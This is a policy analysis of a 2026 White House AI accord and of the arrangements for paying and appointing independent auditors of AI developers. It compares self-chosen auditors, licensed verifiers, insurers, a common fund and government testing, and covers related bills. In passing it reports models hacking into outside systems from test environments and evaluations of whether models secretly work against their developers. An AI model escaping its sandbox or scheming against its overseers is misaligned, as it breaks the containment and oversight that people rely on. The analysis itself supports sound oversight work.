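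## The White House accord and the question of who pays the auditor

The audit rules in Illinois and California take effect in 2028 and 2029. Until then, the main American commitment to outside review is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to work with an independent auditor but chooses the auditor itself.

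### Four layers of control

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

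The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of controls and audits that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems "in unintended ways".
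2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking followed several incidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

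The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of checking compliance.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

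- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The companies will also write those standards, so the first audits may test the companies against their own rules. The weakest commitment in the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) is the board meeting, which the companies only "will aim" to hold. If the committees meet in January, they will probably have no audit report, because the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish.

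### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define an independent auditor. According to the National Law Review, it has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, on how they should test, or on whether anyone outside the company sees the results. The government does not select or approve the auditors either.

The accord's text would allow a developer to hire a consultancy that helped design its controls, limit the audit to cybersecurity, show the report only to its board and still meet every deadline. Nothing suggests that any signatory plans to do this.

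People also disagree about whom to trust. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An accounting firm would avoid that criticism but might not know how to test a model.

### The auditors named so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside reviewers and linked them to the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator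 METR employee-level access to its models*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a developer can still remove from an outside evaluator's report. The report examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

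Accenture's independence is harder to defend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

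Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but Arthur Andersen was also too large to depend on Enron's. A harsh report on Anthropic's models could also hurt Accenture's joint business with Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results.

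Goodfire will help monitor and debug models as OpenAI trains them, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. If Goodfire later judged the same models, it would face a self-review threat.

Apollo has better publication terms than METR accepted for its summer placement at OpenAI, when METR could not independently disclose redactions. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

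Outside assessors still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

The other four signatories do not seem to have named auditors under the accord, though Google could cite the audit of Google DeepMind by AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute.

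### An assessor's criticism and the administration's case

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour, leaving customers and regulators unsure what either audit was worth. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on assessors' quality. She also wants reports to state what the assessor did not examine.

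Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Schellman could win business if developers had to use accredited assessors, and small research groups might lose it. But anyone can check her main criticism against the accord's text. She also concedes that assurance firms are not automatically qualified to judge how a model behaves, which counts against her own profession.

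The administration wants companies to police themselves, mainly because it fears that regulation would slow American AI companies while China catches up. The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology, and leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry standards. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

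Starting this way has some merit. The companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit an advanced model, so a detailed law written now might lock in bad methods.

This is a good argument for leaving the methods open, but a weaker one for leaving out conflicts of interest, since accountants already have detailed rules on them that a one-page accord could have cited. Because the promise is voluntary, a company that expects a bad report can also narrow the audit or let it run late, even though that is when an audit would be most useful.

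The administration has also resisted mandatory state rules. In February, its officials told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Developers who choose and pay

The accord does not address payment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It pays Accenture and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

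The simplest option is the client-pays model, in which the developer pays its own auditor. Desai's profession works this way, and so will the audits that Illinois requires. The developer has money, knows what needs testing and can start at once.

Evidence from other industries mostly suggests that reviewers are less reliable when the companies they review choose or pay them. In Gujarat, false pollution readings fell sharply when industrial plants no longer chose their auditors, and credit ratings rose when issuers began to pay for them. Financial audits are the best counterexample, but audit committees, limits on consulting and a public inspector all constrain that market, and the accord provides only the committee.

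### Licensed verifiers who compete for business

Under a second arrangement, the government licenses private verifiers and developers must hire one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

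Supporters argue that legislators know less about advanced AI than developers do, and that any test written into law will soon be out of date. The law would therefore set the required outcome and let verifiers compete to find the best way to check for it. Fathom (2026) adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

LawAI objects that the developer would usually still choose and pay the verifier. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient, because their customers are the companies under review. Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank cannot replace a strict examiner with a more lenient one.

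The threat of losing a licence helps only if the regulator can recognise bad work. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment there, but auditors kept reporting false readings. Credit rating agencies also have a regulator.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, would create such a system for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A new official in the Commerce Department would license verifiers and set rules on their conflicts of interest. Verifiers would have to report where their money comes from and demonstrate their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

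That requirement is hard to reconcile with the verifiers' business model. Few companies are large enough to need a licensed verifier, so an organisation that did only verification would get all its income from a handful of AI developers. If the department read the clause strictly, hardly any verifier would qualify. If it treated income from several developers as sufficient for independence, it would overlook the developers' shared interest in lenient reviews.

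The bill gives verifiers reasons to be strict. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so verifiers have a reason to document problems in writing.

The standard itself leaves much to judgment, however. Protection is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. If the developer forecasts that the model will save 500 lives by speeding up drug research, the verifier could approve it. Both estimates are guesses, and the developer has every reason to overestimate the benefit.

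### Insurers who would bear the loss

LawAI instead proposes a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance for harm from their models. An insurer that misjudged a developer would then lose its own money. The insurer could employ its own testers or choose an outside firm, and could charge more for a model with weak safeguards or refuse to cover it.

The developer would still pay, through its premiums, and could shop for a cheaper insurer. But an insurer that won business by ignoring danger would later pay the claims, whereas a lenient auditor may lose nothing unless someone sues or a regulator steps in.

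This works only for losses the insurer has to cover. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and there is a 1% yearly chance of an incident that does $100 billion of damage, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, while society's is $1 billion. A $20 million assessment that halved the risk would save the insurer $5 million a year and everyone else about $495 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. A higher limit would help, but few insurers may want to offer one.

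Insurers may also prefer to keep a bad report private, because lawyers could use it against the insured company. A law could require insurers to publish these reports.

A good precedent is the association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, tell this story but acknowledge that AI could do harm on a global scale. Boilers exploded one at a time, which gave insurers claims to learn from and kept each loss affordable. Insurance therefore looks better suited to the smaller, more frequent failures of AI than to catastrophes.

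### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie mainly want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. Five such companies would together contribute $50 million to $250 million. By comparison, METR secured roughly $71 million in donations in the six months to August 2026.

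An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualified as an assessor, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel. Because developers would not award the contracts, they could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another one.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending of its own, so OpenAI and Anthropic might pay much less than Google for models that are just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's measure of development spending would be fairer, since it counts costs whether or not a company records them as capital.

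The developers would still have influence as a group. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, companies unhappy with strict assessors could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the public inspector of American auditors, would remove that threat but require a law.

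This arrangement has the most direct experimental support of the five, because Gujarat's reform also paid auditors from a central fund. But the fund was only one part of that reform, and a central fund might do much less if assessors could form long relationships with the companies they assess or if nobody checked their work.

### Testing by the government

The government could also test models itself. In an executive order of June 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or approval, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that the White House postponed the signing under pressure from industry, and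 that some companies wanted only 14 days.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said outside audits are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by Amuse on X. Taxpayers would pay the testers and officials would appoint them, so developers could not choose them or cut their income.

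Political influence would replace commercial influence. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for ideological reasons. An administration could also let a dangerous model through. The June order includes a promise to get the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly", which might put pressure on an official who wanted another month of tests.

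The record of government inspection is mixed. Nuclear inspectors have better access than any AI evaluator, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant keep running with a hole in its reactor lid. The comparison of high-risk fields by Stein and colleagues favours public testing but did not measure whether the audits worked.

The six questions give different answers for each arrangement.

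| | Developer hires, under the accord | Licensed verifier, under the FRONTIER Act | Insurer | Common fund | Government, under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations | The insurer | The fund | Federal officials |
| Who pays them? | Usually the developer; some nonprofits use donations | The developer | The insurer, from the developer's premiums | Developers jointly | Taxpayers |
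| Who can remove them? | The developer | The developer can switch; Commerce can revoke a licence | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers | The fund | Federal officials |
| What may they see? | Whatever the contract allows | Unredacted records at any time | Whatever the insurer requires for cover | "Sufficient access", not yet defined | The model, if the developer submits it |
| Who must act on their findings? | The board committee should see that the company fixes problems | The developer; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The developer, or it may pay more or lose cover | Nobody, unless a law requires it | Nobody; the order creates no power to block a release |
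| Who may publish? | Depends on the contract | Reports go to Commerce, with rules on redaction | Not settled | Not settled | The order leaves the public little view of the tests |

### The bills in Congress and the states

The FRONTIER Act would draw on both the client-pays and licensed models. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor would not need a licence, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would publish the report with redactions.

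The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend work on the model for an initial 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

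Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It went to two House committees and has six sponsors, three from each party, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The sponsors are now rewriting the bill. The July version would have stopped states, including Illinois, from imposing their own audit requirements. The new version would let stronger state laws stand, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, but the full text is not yet public (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, the head of the trade group CCIA argued for consistent national rules, while a privacy campaigner wanted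 Congress to build on the strongest state protections (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which may improve the prospects of mandatory audits or of Gottheimer's government review.

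Some states have gone ahead without Congress. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, according to LawAI. A developer certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but not full protection from lawsuits. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

The position in California is less clear. LawAI describes SB 813 as a failed bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. CalMatters describes it as the law that leaves a state agency to regulate verifiers. Probably the legal protection failed and the plan to regulate verifiers survived.

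Conflicts of interest matter more when a developer can use a certificate for legal protection in court. The developer has more reason to seek a lenient verifier, and if the verifier is wrong, the people harmed may find it harder to win compensation. Connecticut's trial could show whether this happens, provided the state compares verifiers' findings with later incidents.

### Who would inspect the auditors

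Auditors' work still needs to be checked under all of these arrangements. A licence shows that an organisation was competent when it applied, and disclosure shows who paid it, but neither shows whether the auditor accepted a weak answer from the developer during an audit.

Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors" for this, modelled on the public inspector of financial auditors. The idea is more useful in AI than in accounting because of redaction. Readers of METR's November report cannot test its conclusions against evidence that Anthropic removed, but an inspector with legal access to the unredacted version could, without publishing any secrets. The inspector could also check who asked for each redaction and why.

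An inspector would not need many staff at first. If each of the accord's six signatories had one audit a year, the inspector could examine all six audits in depth instead of taking a sample. A developer would then gain little by shopping for a lenient auditor, since someone it had not chosen would read the same files.

Finding inspectors would be difficult, because the people able to judge a model evaluation mostly work for developers or for the evaluators they would inspect. The KPMG scandal, in which an audit firm obtained its inspector's confidential plans, shows what can happen when staff move between the inspector and the firm. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to review their own staff's independence. It would also let expert panels advise on granting and revoking licences, and those panels would need conflict-of-interest rules too.

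Under the bill, one Commerce Department official would both license and oversee verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint that official and also decide whether to suspend a model, so a secretary who wanted American companies to move quickly could influence every stage. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry, but only the Commerce Department could revoke a licence.
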